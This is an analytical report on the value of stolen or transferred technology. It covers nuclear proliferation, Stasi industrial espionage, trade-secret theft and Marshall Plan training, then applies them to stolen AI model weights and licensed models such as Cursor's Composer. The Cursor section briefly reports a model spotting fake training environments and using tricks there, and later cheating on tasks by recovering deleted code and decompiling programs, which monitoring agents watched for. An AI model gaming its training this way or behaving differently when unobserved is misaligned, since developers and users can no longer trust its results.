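Khan later sold equipment and plans to other states, including Libya, which was promised something close to a complete weapons complex. Dennis doubted that anyone in Libya could have used it. The country had already bought advanced conventional arms that nobody in its forces could operate, and he expected it to remain dependent on the seller for every skill it lacked. Khan himself said that the Libyans and the Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained people and technical know-how. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted the program mainly as something to bargain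 away, in which case its failure is weaker evidence that a lack of skill was the obstacle.

Buying from Khan also made a weapons program easier to detect. All of his customers used the same parts, so American and British intelligence could follow the shipments, and by 2000 they knew that he was supplying Libya. Montgomery concludes that the spread of these centrifuges slowed the programs of the countries that received them. North Korea fits his account less well, because Khan's technology was worth much more to a buyer that could manufacture it. North Korea chose a better design than Libya and Iran had, moved quickly to make the parts at home, and probably succeeded by 2009.

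Iraq's weapons program tested whether money and modern equipment could replace experience. It began in the mid-1970s with ample funds, a fairly large technical workforce, computers, relevant software and a thorough search of the published literature. It bought much specialised equipment from Western companies. By 1991, when war ended the effort, it had produced at least five designs, each better than the one before, but no final one. Inspectors blamed this on a shortage of skilled people. Iraq was not a clean test either, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed the program's original route to nuclear material and export controls stopped some purchases. Dennis notes that foreign intelligence agencies had misjudged Iraq because they assumed it would start where other countries had left off, when it was actually repeating early American work.

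### Teams and managers

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that biological weapons programs could employ skilled people and still fail to combine what they knew. She studied archives and interviewed former American and Soviet scientists. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) concludes that gathering the relevant information and expertise was not enough for success, which also depended on intangible factors.

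Organisation and management were prominent among these. In the book that followed, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) subtitles the chapter on the Soviet program "failed integration". In a review of the book, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) reports that poor organisation and management caused trouble in even the most capable programs, and that much of the evidence comes from Soviet and Iraqi scientists. He also cautions against reading too much into her thesis, which is that success is likelier in some settings than in others, not that large programs can never succeed.

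Her findings suggest that a copied document or a recruited expert is worth less to an organisation whose teams do not share results. They also make the nuclear cases harder to interpret, because a follower may have been slow due to bad management, which transferred know-how would not have fixed.

Successful nuclear programs mostly trained their own people. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that they almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Many sent their own scientists abroad, often to civilian nuclear laboratories, and brought them home to teach others. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would leave for hostile states. No mass exodus followed, although Dennis cites evidence that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

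Carrigan also gives an example of how small the missing knowledge can be. Iran had the materials and plenty of information for its centrifuges, but many of the machines destroyed themselves and the engineers did not know why. The cause was a habit of the technicians who assembled them. An experienced colleague would probably have corrected the habit on the first day. The Iranians found the cause by trial and error, and lost a number of machines and probably some weeks.

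### A delay that shrinks with time

In that case, the missing knowledge caused a delay of only weeks. Dennis similarly argues that a lack of tacit knowledge will seldom stop a weapons program, though the program will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay is still useful to governments that want to prevent the spread of weapons, because it gives diplomacy and sanctions time to work.

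The delay also gets shorter as a technology ages, because people build the skill into equipment. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. When it was new, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train their staff to use it. Similarly, in the 1930s a physicist building a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, needed somebody who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley. Today a company can order an accelerator for its factory.

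MacKenzie and Spinardi had used the same premise to argue, more radically, that humanity could in a sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work for about two generations and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge might disappear. Documents and old weapons would remain, but a state that wanted new ones would have to reinvent much of the craft.

MacKenzie and Spinardi heavily qualified the idea. Everyone would still know that nuclear weapons are possible, and that knowledge alone encourages and guides attempts to build them. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French government that a bomb was not only for superpowers, and China's in 1964 had a similar effect on other developing countries. Useful skills also survive in civilian nuclear power and other industries. Past programs may also have been more elaborate than necessary because they were meant to lead to large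 modern arsenals. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a state with more modest aims would need much less of the old skill.

In the American Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the Livermore laboratory hired young physicists with new doctorates and no background in weapons, and asked them to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. This is strong evidence that able outsiders did not need secret documents to design a bomb, but weaker evidence about tacit knowledge. The physicists built nothing, so they never faced the manufacturing problems that had occupied the Soviet and British teams. They also had help from experienced laboratory staff, who worked out the results of experiments that the physicists described in writing.

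In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes from the history of centrifuges in twenty countries that nearly all states could now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help. His team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. Fourteen countries had succeeded with what he calls "a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). His explanation is that the machines needed for a weapons program had hardly changed in half a century, while most countries' general engineering ability had kept growing.

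Kemp's evidence seriously challenges a strong reading of the other cases. Tacit knowledge may have been necessary every time, but if a small team with ordinary engineering skills can acquire it in a year or two, the need for it delays copying only briefly. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that a state must still know how to run a research and development program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. He and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agree on this, although they studied different weapons. His cases also concern the production of material, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees placed most of the judgment in weapon design.

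Some of the disagreement comes from treating tacit knowledge as something fixed that a program either has or lacks. Benjamin Sims has proposed a transactional view, in which tacit knowledge depends on the exchange between particular people. The habit that wrecked Iran's centrifuges was obvious to anyone who had built one, but nobody else noticed it. So documents that are nearly complete for one reader can be useless to another.

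### What carries over to model weights

MacKenzie and Spinardi remark in passing that it is much easier to copy a computer program than to write it, and the same is true of model weights. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions for building a bomb, but it had to create an industry before it could follow them. A weights file is the finished product, and a copy is identical to the original, whereas the Soviet and British bombs both differed from the American one.

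The nuclear cases offer little guidance about a thief who only wants to run the model. The theft of a finished bomb would be a better comparison, but even that understates the thief's gain, because a model file, unlike a bomb, can be used more than once and copied without limit. The chips and engineers needed to run a model have many ordinary uses, and a thief can get at least some of them far more easily than fissile material. Only Libya's case seems relevant, because a government with nobody able to operate a large computing cluster might have a stolen model for some time before getting any use out of it.

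Adapting a model is more like Britain's experience. The British knew that the original worked, but once they changed it for their own purposes, they could no longer be sure and had to test the new version. Someone who retrains a stolen model also has to test it, because retraining may damage abilities that the lab had carefully balanced. Five years of British work depended on the first test, whereas a developer making a modest change to a model can often retrain it in days, measure the result and, if necessary, start again from the untouched copy.

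These cases are most relevant to building a successor model. A thief with only the weights starts that work with less than Khariton did, because Fuchs's papers described how to put the bomb together and a weights file contains no instructions for building the model. But the thief has a working specimen to query and measure, which Khariton never had, so a captured aircraft is a closer parallel than a set of drawings.

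Which of these programs a thief most resembles depends on what it can already do. The Soviet Union in 1945 had good physicists but almost none of the industry it needed. A company that trains its own large models already has the chips, the software and skilled staff. It is more like a country moving from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, a step that three of the four countries that followed the United States took faster than it did. Such a company might still need years to build on what it stole. Livermore's staff were able, well funded and fully informed, and they still took two and a half years to produce something new that worked.

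A delay in copying would matter far more in AI than it did for nuclear weapons. The Soviet bomb of 1949 would have been almost as valuable to Stalin in 1951, because better American bombs did not make it useless as a deterrent. But open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so a thief who spent a year learning to improve a stolen model could probably download a better one by then. If the thief's aim is to compete, the delay can therefore use up the whole benefit of the theft.

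Kemp's findings also depend on the standard staying fixed. Countries only had to match the centrifuge of the 1960s because it remained good enough for their purposes. A thief competing with an AI lab has to keep up as the lab's models improve.

Relearning is probably quicker in AI than in weapons design, because most AI experiments are small and give an answer within hours or days. The exceptions are the largest training runs, which are rare and expensive, as nuclear tests were. A lab's sense of which results from small experiments will hold at that scale is likely to be the hardest part for an outsider to recreate. A rival may be able to hire people who already have it, since AI researchers change employers all the time, whereas laws and secrecy kept weapons designers from taking their skill to another country.

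## What economists and historians have measured about stolen and transferred technology

Few countries have built nuclear weapons, and no two did so under the same conditions. Economists have more cases to study with ordinary technology, because companies imitate, buy and steal it all the time. They have measured how much an imitator saves, how far theft narrows a technological gap and how long the gain lasts.

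### What an imitator saves

The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries what it took to imitate 48 new products legally. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that imitation cost on average about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% of the time, even though imitators could study the finished product on the market. These costs run from applied research through a pilot plant to the start of manufacturing and marketing.

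The ratio varied a lot between products. It depended partly on how much of the innovator's spending had gone to research, presumably because an imitator can skip some research but still has to build a factory. Patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of 33 products, and competitors imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years.

A thief who copies a weights file avoids nearly all of these costs, so Mansfield's figures are of little use for estimating what it takes to run a stolen model. They are more relevant to a lab that has seen what a rival's model can do and wants to build one like it. Because they cover only lawful imitation, they reflect the value of seeing the product but not what secret documents would add.

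### Twenty years of East German espionage

Successful thieves rarely leave records that outsiders can study. East Germany is an exception, because a database of what its foreign intelligence service received from informants survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) used the database to test whether the industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts.

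The Stasi, the ministry that ran the spying, had tagged each item with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. An item tagged "microelectronics" and "chemistry" counted toward both electronics and chemicals. They could place about 152,000 items in at least one industry, and about 100,000 of these concerned computers and electronics.

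They then estimated each industry's total factor productivity, or its output from a given amount of labour and capital, in East and West Germany. For each industry, they compared the information received over three years, relative to the industry's output, with the change in the productivity gap over the next three. They adjusted for lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries in a given year, patent applications and the size of the gap at the start.

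Industries with more stolen information caught up faster. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items of information per million euros of output, narrowed an industry's gap by 6.9 percentage points.

The Stasi may have aimed its spies at industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson tested for this in two ways. The first test used only the information they would expect from informants already active in 1970, before any later change of targets, and the second used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. East German spying also did not predict that any of 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the stolen material, would catch up with West Germany, so a slowdown in West German industry is unlikely to explain the results.

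The total effect of espionage was modest. In 1989 East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry, and by the 2017 estimate it would have been about 33% as productive without espionage. The published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), estimates that the ratio would have been 13.3% lower, about twice the earlier effect. The underlying estimate had hardly changed, since a think tank's summary, ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), gives it as 7.3 percentage points, compared with 6.9 before. The totals therefore seem to depend heavily on how one adds up small effects over two decades.

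Espionage mattered more in electronics, the industry where the Stasi stole most, but East Germany still lost ground. West German electronics was about 4.8 times as productive as East German electronics in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the ratio would have reached 6.6 by 1989. By that estimate, theft prevented about three-quarters of the increase.

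Most of the stolen material seems to have been of little use. The Stasi graded many of the items it received and rated only 2.8% of the graded ones "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while items graded "valuable" or average had no detectable effect. Items the Stasi rated low also appeared to help, so the grades were an imperfect guide.

East Germany gained most from stolen information in industries where it was already close to the West German level. Each item of information had about twelve times as much effect in the industries with the smallest gap as in those with the largest, where the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the stronger industries were better able to use stolen knowledge, as the idea of absorptive capacity predicts.

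The study's strength is its nearly complete records from the thief's side. But it describes one planned economy under a Western trade embargo. That country had few legal ways to get the same technology, so it may have gained more from theft than a country with open access would. The study also measures a steady flow of information over twenty years and cannot show what a single theft achieved.

### What happened to East Germany's own research

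Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information was associated with about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output over the next three years, when the average was 0.31 applications. Patents are a rough measure of research, and this result is statistically weaker than the one on productivity, but it implies that industries did much less research of their own when the Stasi supplied them with stolen information.

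Some of that was intentional. The Stasi counted savings on research as a benefit of its work and put them at 75 million East German marks. But in a simulation without espionage, Glitz and Meyersson find that the research East German industries gave up would have offset roughly a quarter of the lost productivity.

Even so, the spying seems to have cost far less than it was worth. Glitz and Meyersson estimate its benefits in 1988 at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark. The last head of the foreign intelligence service gave its annual operating budget as 13.5 million Deutsche Mark and 17.5 million East German marks. Glitz and Meyersson advise caution with these figures, and the budget may leave out much of the cost, but even a hundredth of the estimated benefits would exceed the stated budget.

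The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the same archives, concluded that the spying was mostly futile as a way of overtaking the West and that East Germany would have been wiser to invest in innovation (Gudrais, *The Seductions of Snooping*). In *Science and the Stasi* (Macrakis, 2009), she argues that every smuggled document kept the country dependent on spying and weakened its own science. She adds that the states that succeed are those that can build stolen ideas into their own research systems.

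Macrakis and the economists mostly asked different questions. Glitz and Meyersson asked whether East German industry did better with espionage than it would have without it, while Macrakis asked whether espionage could make the country a leader. They agree on her question, since Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a way to lead the world, in remarks that OODA Loop reprints. Macrakis said the economists had "basically quantified" her findings, according to Georgia Tech, where she taught.

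By around 1970, East German engineers had reverse engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 a company in Dresden was building 80 to 100 computers a year. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena, a manufacturer with a Stasi office on its premises, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a new one-megabit memory chip. Within two years, informants had delivered a memory chip and information about manufacturing it, but these did not enable the company to produce such chips at a competitive standard. Macrakis names this project as the main reason industrial espionage "hit a wall", because it demanded far more than copying the earlier computers had.

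### Recent thefts from American companies

The best recent evidence concerns the victims of theft. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets, mostly from American firms. Investigators attributed 129 of them to China, and semiconductors were the most frequent target. In 126 cases, the thief delivered the information to somebody who could use it. The other 38 attempts failed and provide a comparison. In one of these, police arrested a paint company's technical director before he could hand over the formulas he had downloaded.

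Victims of successful thefts lost about 40% of their revenue within five years compared with other firms in the same industry, and their research spending fell by a similar amount. Victims of failed attempts had no such losses. If targeted firms had already been heading for decline, the victims of failed attempts should have declined too, unless firms with poor security were also worse run in other ways.

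The victims' losses did not turn into visible gains for China. Ten years after the first known theft in an industry, American exports had fallen by 40% and world exports by 10%, while Chinese exports had only recovered from an initial drop. Perhaps the recipients could not make full use of the stolen technology, but Chinese firms might also have used it to replace imports, which would not appear in export figures. Chinese exports also rose in industries where the theft had failed, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the successful thefts. Kao and Tadepalli could rarely identify the company that received the secrets, and their study is much stronger evidence that theft harms the victims than that it benefits the thieves.

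They could also count only thefts that somebody detected and reported. Thieves who avoid detection may be more skilled, or may steal things whose loss nobody notices.

The losses were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that technology in a fast-moving industry soon becomes obsolete, so losing a secret does less harm. They do not rule out others, such as that firms in slow-moving industries are less able to develop new technology to replace what was stolen. If their explanation is correct, it supports the view that stolen AI models will lose their value quickly. But their estimates combine chips with plastics, medicines and aircraft, and do not show how much a stolen chip design is worth.

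### Machines with and without training

An ideal experiment on how much skill adds to technology would give some firms only equipment, others only training and others both. The Marshall Plan came close to this in Italy in the 1950s. Small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions could apply to send managers on study trips to American firms, to buy advanced American machines with subsidised loans, or both. In 1952, after the firms had applied, the United States unexpectedly cut the budget and limited the programme to one small province in each region. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) compared applicants in those provinces with similar applicants excluded by the cut.

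| What the firm received | Productivity compared with excluded applicants | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines only | 8.7% higher after 5 years, 19.8% after 10 | No further gain |
| Management training only | 15% higher after 1 year, 49.3% after 15 | Still growing at the end of the study |
| Both | Increased by more than the two separate effects together | |

The figures for machines come from an earlier draft, Giorcelli (2016), and those for training come from Giorcelli's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*. Giorcelli concludes there that firms with new machines were no better off in the long run than those without. That seems too strong, since a gain that stops growing has not disappeared, but the difference between the firms that received machines and those that received training is clear. Training also helped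 firms survive, with 90% of trained firms still operating after 15 years, compared with 68% of their comparison group.

The machines were far better than anything the firms could buy at home. An American bottle-washing machine could wash up to 200 bottles a minute, while a European one took three minutes to wash 50, according to Giorcelli's *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (2023). But the machines mainly helped firms that were already more productive, much as stolen information had helped East Germany's stronger industries. Training helped most at larger firms that had previously been less productive.

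The visits lasted only four to six weeks, and the American hosts did not always show their latest methods. The managers learned fairly simple practices, such as maintaining machines regularly and keeping track of orders. More than 90% of the trained firms adopted the new practices within three years and still used them 15 years later. The firms could choose among the practices and adapt them, which Giorcelli considers a main reason for the program's success. In the ten years after the program began, the Italian participants' productivity grew 7.8% faster than that of their American hosts.

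The know-how did not spread to neighbouring firms. One likely reason is that the managers, unlike AI researchers, rarely changed employers. Of those who had visited the United States, 88% still worked for the same firm 15 years later.

This is the most convincing of the studies on the value of skills, because the firms affected by the budget cut were similar beforehand to those that weren't. The comparison between machines and training is weaker, because firms chose which to apply for. The training also covered general management, not how to build or improve the machines. The study shows that equipment does more for a well-run firm, but it doesn't measure how much the designers' own knowledge would have added.

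### Products too complex to copy

Unlike the Italian firms, which could use an American machine without being able to make one, a government that steals the design of a fighter aircraft has to build it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this has become much harder. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, whereas China has struggled to make fighters that rival American ones. The paper attributes the difference to an exponential increase in the complexity of weapons, and concludes that imitation "no longer saves time or money".

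Small faults account for much of the problem. Gilli and Gilli's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. A modern fighter also runs on millions of lines of software. In War on the Rocks, they call 5.9 defects per thousand lines a relatively small rate, but at that rate five million lines would contain almost 30,000 defects. Stolen plans may show what the finished part looks like, but not how its makers found and fixed such faults.

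Michael Horowitz, Shahryar Pasandideh and colleagues responded to the article in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2019). Imitation could have helped China even though it still lags, which is a difficulty for the article's argument. East German electronics also fell further behind while the Stasi was stealing from Western companies, but Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the gap would have been much wider without the thefts. Showing that espionage was useless would require an estimate of where Chinese aircraft would be without it.

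There is also evidence that foreign technology did help China. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, attributes the better quality of Chinese weapons to improved manufacturing combined with foreign components and technology, some obtained by spying. It also says that China's own applied research was not yet good enough to build modern weapons, except in a few areas such as missiles. This fits a weaker version of Gilli and Gilli's claim, in which theft saves time only for a country that can already make most of the product.

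### From factories to model weights

Nearly all the technologies in these studies were physical products or ways of making them. Stolen chip plans are useless until somebody builds a plant that can produce the chip, and that step caused much of the cost and delay in the East German and Chinese cases. Someone who copies a model's weights skips that step, and the complexity that Gilli and Gilli describe is no obstacle because the copy is exact.

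A thief who only runs the model is therefore more like an Italian firm that bought an American machine than like a government with stolen blueprints. The machine worked without its designers, helped well-run firms most and did not improve with time. But it stayed useful for ten years or more, far longer than a stolen model is likely to stay ahead of open-weight models.

A thief who wants to build a successor model is more like East Germany's electronics industry. With a constant supply of stolen information, that industry improved almost as fast as its West German rival for 17 years, but it never caught up. A lab that repeatedly stole models might keep pace in the same way, as long as it was already good enough to learn from them. The weights of a leading model would also belong with the few "very valuable" items the Stasi stole, so stealing them could probably have a larger effect than stealing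 the average document did.

Relying on stolen models could also make a company worse at training its own. If it could count on a fresh copy every few months, it would have less reason to pay for large training runs, and its staff would get less practice at them. It would notice the loss of skill only when the victim improved its security and the supply stopped. The evidence comes mainly from one country, where the state directed both the spying and the research. A company with strong competitors might instead spend the savings on more research.

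## Companies that built on models trained by others

Several companies have lawfully obtained the weights of someone else's model, either by licensing them from the developer or by downloading an open-weight model. These cases are the nearest thing to an experiment on what an organisation can do with another lab's weights, though lawful users often get documents, software and support that a thief would not.

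### Microsoft and Apple

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and may use its models in return. Under terms the two companies signed in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 (OpenAI, 2025). Its rights to OpenAI's research last through 2030, or until a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that matches people at most work), if that happens sooner. Research here means "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". It does not include weights, architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning a model, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those.

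The agreement therefore makes almost the same distinction as the one between a copied file and the know-how of the lab that made it. OpenAI evidently considered its methods worth protecting separately from its models. "Research" also covers models that OpenAI builds only for internal use, which are often the ones a thief would most want.

The companies amended the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft announced that it would keep its licence for models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. It did not mention research methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier terms for research methods still hold.

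Under the October terms Microsoft was entitled to the know-how as well as the weights, so this is a poor test of having the weights without the know-how. But a company may be entitled to know-how and still have trouble getting it. The Information described a video call in the autumn of 2024 between leaders of the two companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI unit, wanted OpenAI's staff to explain how their latest model, o1, worked. He was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it had made o1 reason before answering. The account comes from one person on the call and two Microsoft employees who heard about it afterwards.

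If the account is accurate, one of the world's largest technology companies had rights to o1 and still needed the model's developers to explain it. Microsoft's engineers could learn what o1 did by running it, but not what training had produced that behavior. The missing documents did not stay valuable for long, because in January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model.

At the time, The Information described Suleyman's progress toward independence from OpenAI as slow. Microsoft's models have improved a great deal since. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) reports that people preferred Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests, and that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding. Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.6 with a newer version by then, so Microsoft was still some months behind. Stan's *Microsoft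 swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026) reports that in July Microsoft began using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps.

By October 2026 Microsoft had also caught up in pretraining. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Suleyman had told staff the company had built a better base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a quarter of the computing power. The model, MAI-Base-2, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 80 billion of them for each token. It still needed post-training. A month later Microsoft AI announced a range of models in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

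Microsoft seems to have used its access to OpenAI's models to judge its own. *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Microsoft's AI head, Suleyman, told staff the company had privately compared the models using technical information it held about OpenAI's. The tests measured how well each model understood and predicted patterns in information. Developers rarely let outsiders test a base model before post-training, so most competitors could not have made this comparison. A thief could also use stolen weights to measure how far behind their own model was at each stage of training. That would save some wasted effort, but it would not show them how to close the gap.

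Microsoft had OpenAI's models for years and was still well behind, but it had other reasons to be slow, so this history is weak evidence that weights are of little help in building a successor. Microsoft was not free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners until the October 2025 agreement. That agreement also limits how much computing power Microsoft may use if it pursues AGI with OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI described the limits as far above the largest systems of the time.

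Microsoft also had little reason to duplicate a model it could already use. After the agreement it owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and it sold OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. A thief whose access could end at any moment would have more reason to build a replacement quickly. But it is just as hard to conclude that the weights made MAI-Base-2 possible, because Microsoft had money, chips, experienced researchers and a claim to OpenAI's methods, and it pretrained the new model itself.

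In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's own. Apple reportedly has full access to Gemini in its own data centres and is allowed to distil it, which means training smaller models on its outputs. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple expected to pay about $1 billion a year. Apple had a sizeable AI staff and the money to train a large model, but its improved Siri assistant was late, and it chose to pay for a finished model that it could adapt. The price is a poor guide to what a stolen copy would fetch, because Apple also gets support, new versions and the right to use the model openly.

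### How Cursor turned Kimi into Composer 2

Cursor, which makes a code editor where AI agents write and change software, has described adapting another company's model in more detail than anyone else. By March 2026 it had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). It offered them models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sold competing coding tools, so Cursor depended on its rivals for its main product.

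On 19 March 2026 Cursor released its own coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Moonshot's staff examined Composer 2, and its origin was public by the next day. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission "a miss". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had authorised access through Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for others. Cursor's heavy retraining had not disguised the model's origin. A thief who sold a retrained copy of stolen weights would run the same risk of discovery, and the lab that lost them would have more reason to look.

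The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists more than fifty contributors and describes the work from the choice of a base model to the final tests.

Cursor compared three open-weight models on three tests. The first tested knowledge of software library details that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. The second had the model reconstruct a file after a long series of edits. The third measured how well it predicted Cursor's private code, which other companies could not have used for training. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the last two, but Kimi K2.5 was far ahead on the first, with 83.2% against 68.9%. Kimi also ran efficiently on Cursor's equipment, and Cursor chose it. The team ignored the models' scores as coding agents because later training changes those scores so much that they are a poor guide to the final result.

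Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them to process each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of the network is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large amount of text, mostly code. Most of the computing went into training on passages of up to 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase used passages of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could process a large project at once, and a final phase used examples of specific coding tasks. Federico Cassano, who led the research, described the continued pretraining as "almost sort of pre-training scale" in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with him and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks.

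To learn how this stage affected reinforcement learning, the team gave three copies of a much smaller Qwen model different amounts of the extra pretraining, then put all three through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting Cursor's code also earned higher rewards. The team could therefore judge a compute-intensive stage of training by a measurement that needs little compute.

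Reinforcement learning came next. The model attempted each coding task several times, and each attempt was a whole working session in which it read files, ran commands and edited code. Cursor tried to make these sessions identical to real ones by running a second copy of its product's servers and giving each session its own virtual computer. Cassano said that realism mattered because the model sometimes detected that an environment was fake and used tricks there that it would not use with customers.

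The training could also fail for reasons that are hard to guess. One group of computers generates the attempts and another updates the weights. Both calculate how likely the model was to choose each token, and rounding errors make their results differ slightly. This matters little in most models, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can send a token to a different expert, and the training program then corrects a part of the network that had nothing to do with the answer. Cursor solved this by having the first group record which experts it used, so that the second could use the same ones.

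Another problem was a fast approximate form of division, which made training break down after about a hundred steps with one compact number format but did no harm with a different format. A newcomer might have spent weeks looking for the cause, as with the assembly habit that wrecked Iran's centrifuges. Cursor has now published the cause, so the next team does not need to find it by experience.

Cursor paid Fireworks to run the model during reinforcement learning, and Dzhulgakov spent much of several months working with Cursor's team. Together they developed a way to update computers on other continents every few minutes by sending only the changes to the weights, which could be a twentieth the size of the full model. This let Cursor use four separate clusters when it could not find a single large one. A thief would find it harder to get such help, because sharing stolen weights with a supplier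 adds to the risk of discovery.

### What the retraining gained

Composer 2 was much better than Kimi K2.5 on Cursor's own test but only somewhat better on public ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives two scores for Kimi on the public tests, one from running it in Cursor's software and one that Moonshot published.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's software | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 | Gain in points |
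| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's engineers) | 36.0 | None | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 10.9 to 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (bug fixes in public projects) | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 0.7 to 8.6 |

The gains are smaller on tests that are less like Cursor's product. CursorBench consists of tasks that Cursor's engineers had given to agents, and Cursor had trained the model in the same software that ran the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 barely beat the score that Moonshot had obtained with its own setup. Part of the improvement from Cursor's training was therefore a better fit between the model and the surrounding software. A thief who wants a stolen model to work inside their own tools would need to do similar training and would benefit from it, but the model would not necessarily become more capable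 in general.

In Cursor's reinforcement learning run, the model's average score and its best score over many attempts both rose. This suggests that the model learned to solve problems that had been beyond it, so fit does not explain everything. If reinforcement learning only made a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, as some researchers argue, the best score should have stayed about the same.

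Composer 2 was also a specialist. Sanger had told Bloomberg that it would not help with taxes or write poems. Cassano compared a model's weights to a storage drive of limited size, which Cursor wanted to fill with software engineering alone. The resulting model competed with leading ones in that field at a much lower price. On CursorBench, it scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and lower than GPT-5.4 (63.9).

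In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, trained from the same Kimi weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that training used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In one kind, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rewrite it so that the program's tests passed. The model found ways to cheat, once recovering deleted code from a leftover temporary file and another time decompiling a program to see how it worked. Cursor used other AI agents to watch for cheating.

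Another method gave the model advice partway through a long session. For example, if the model called a tool that did not exist, the training program inserted a list of the available tools at that point and taught the model to act as it would have if it had seen the list. A single score at the end of hundreds of steps would probably not have taught the model this.

This second round also raised the model's scores on public benchmarks. Cursor's *Composer* page lists a score of 79.8% for Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points above Composer 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 77.8%. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3%, level with Opus 4.7 but far below GPT-5.5's 82.7%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports an outside comparison by Artificial Analysis, which ran each model in its own maker's software. Composer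 2.5 came third with 63 points, behind Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65. It cost 44 cents per task, against $4.14 for Opus 4.7.

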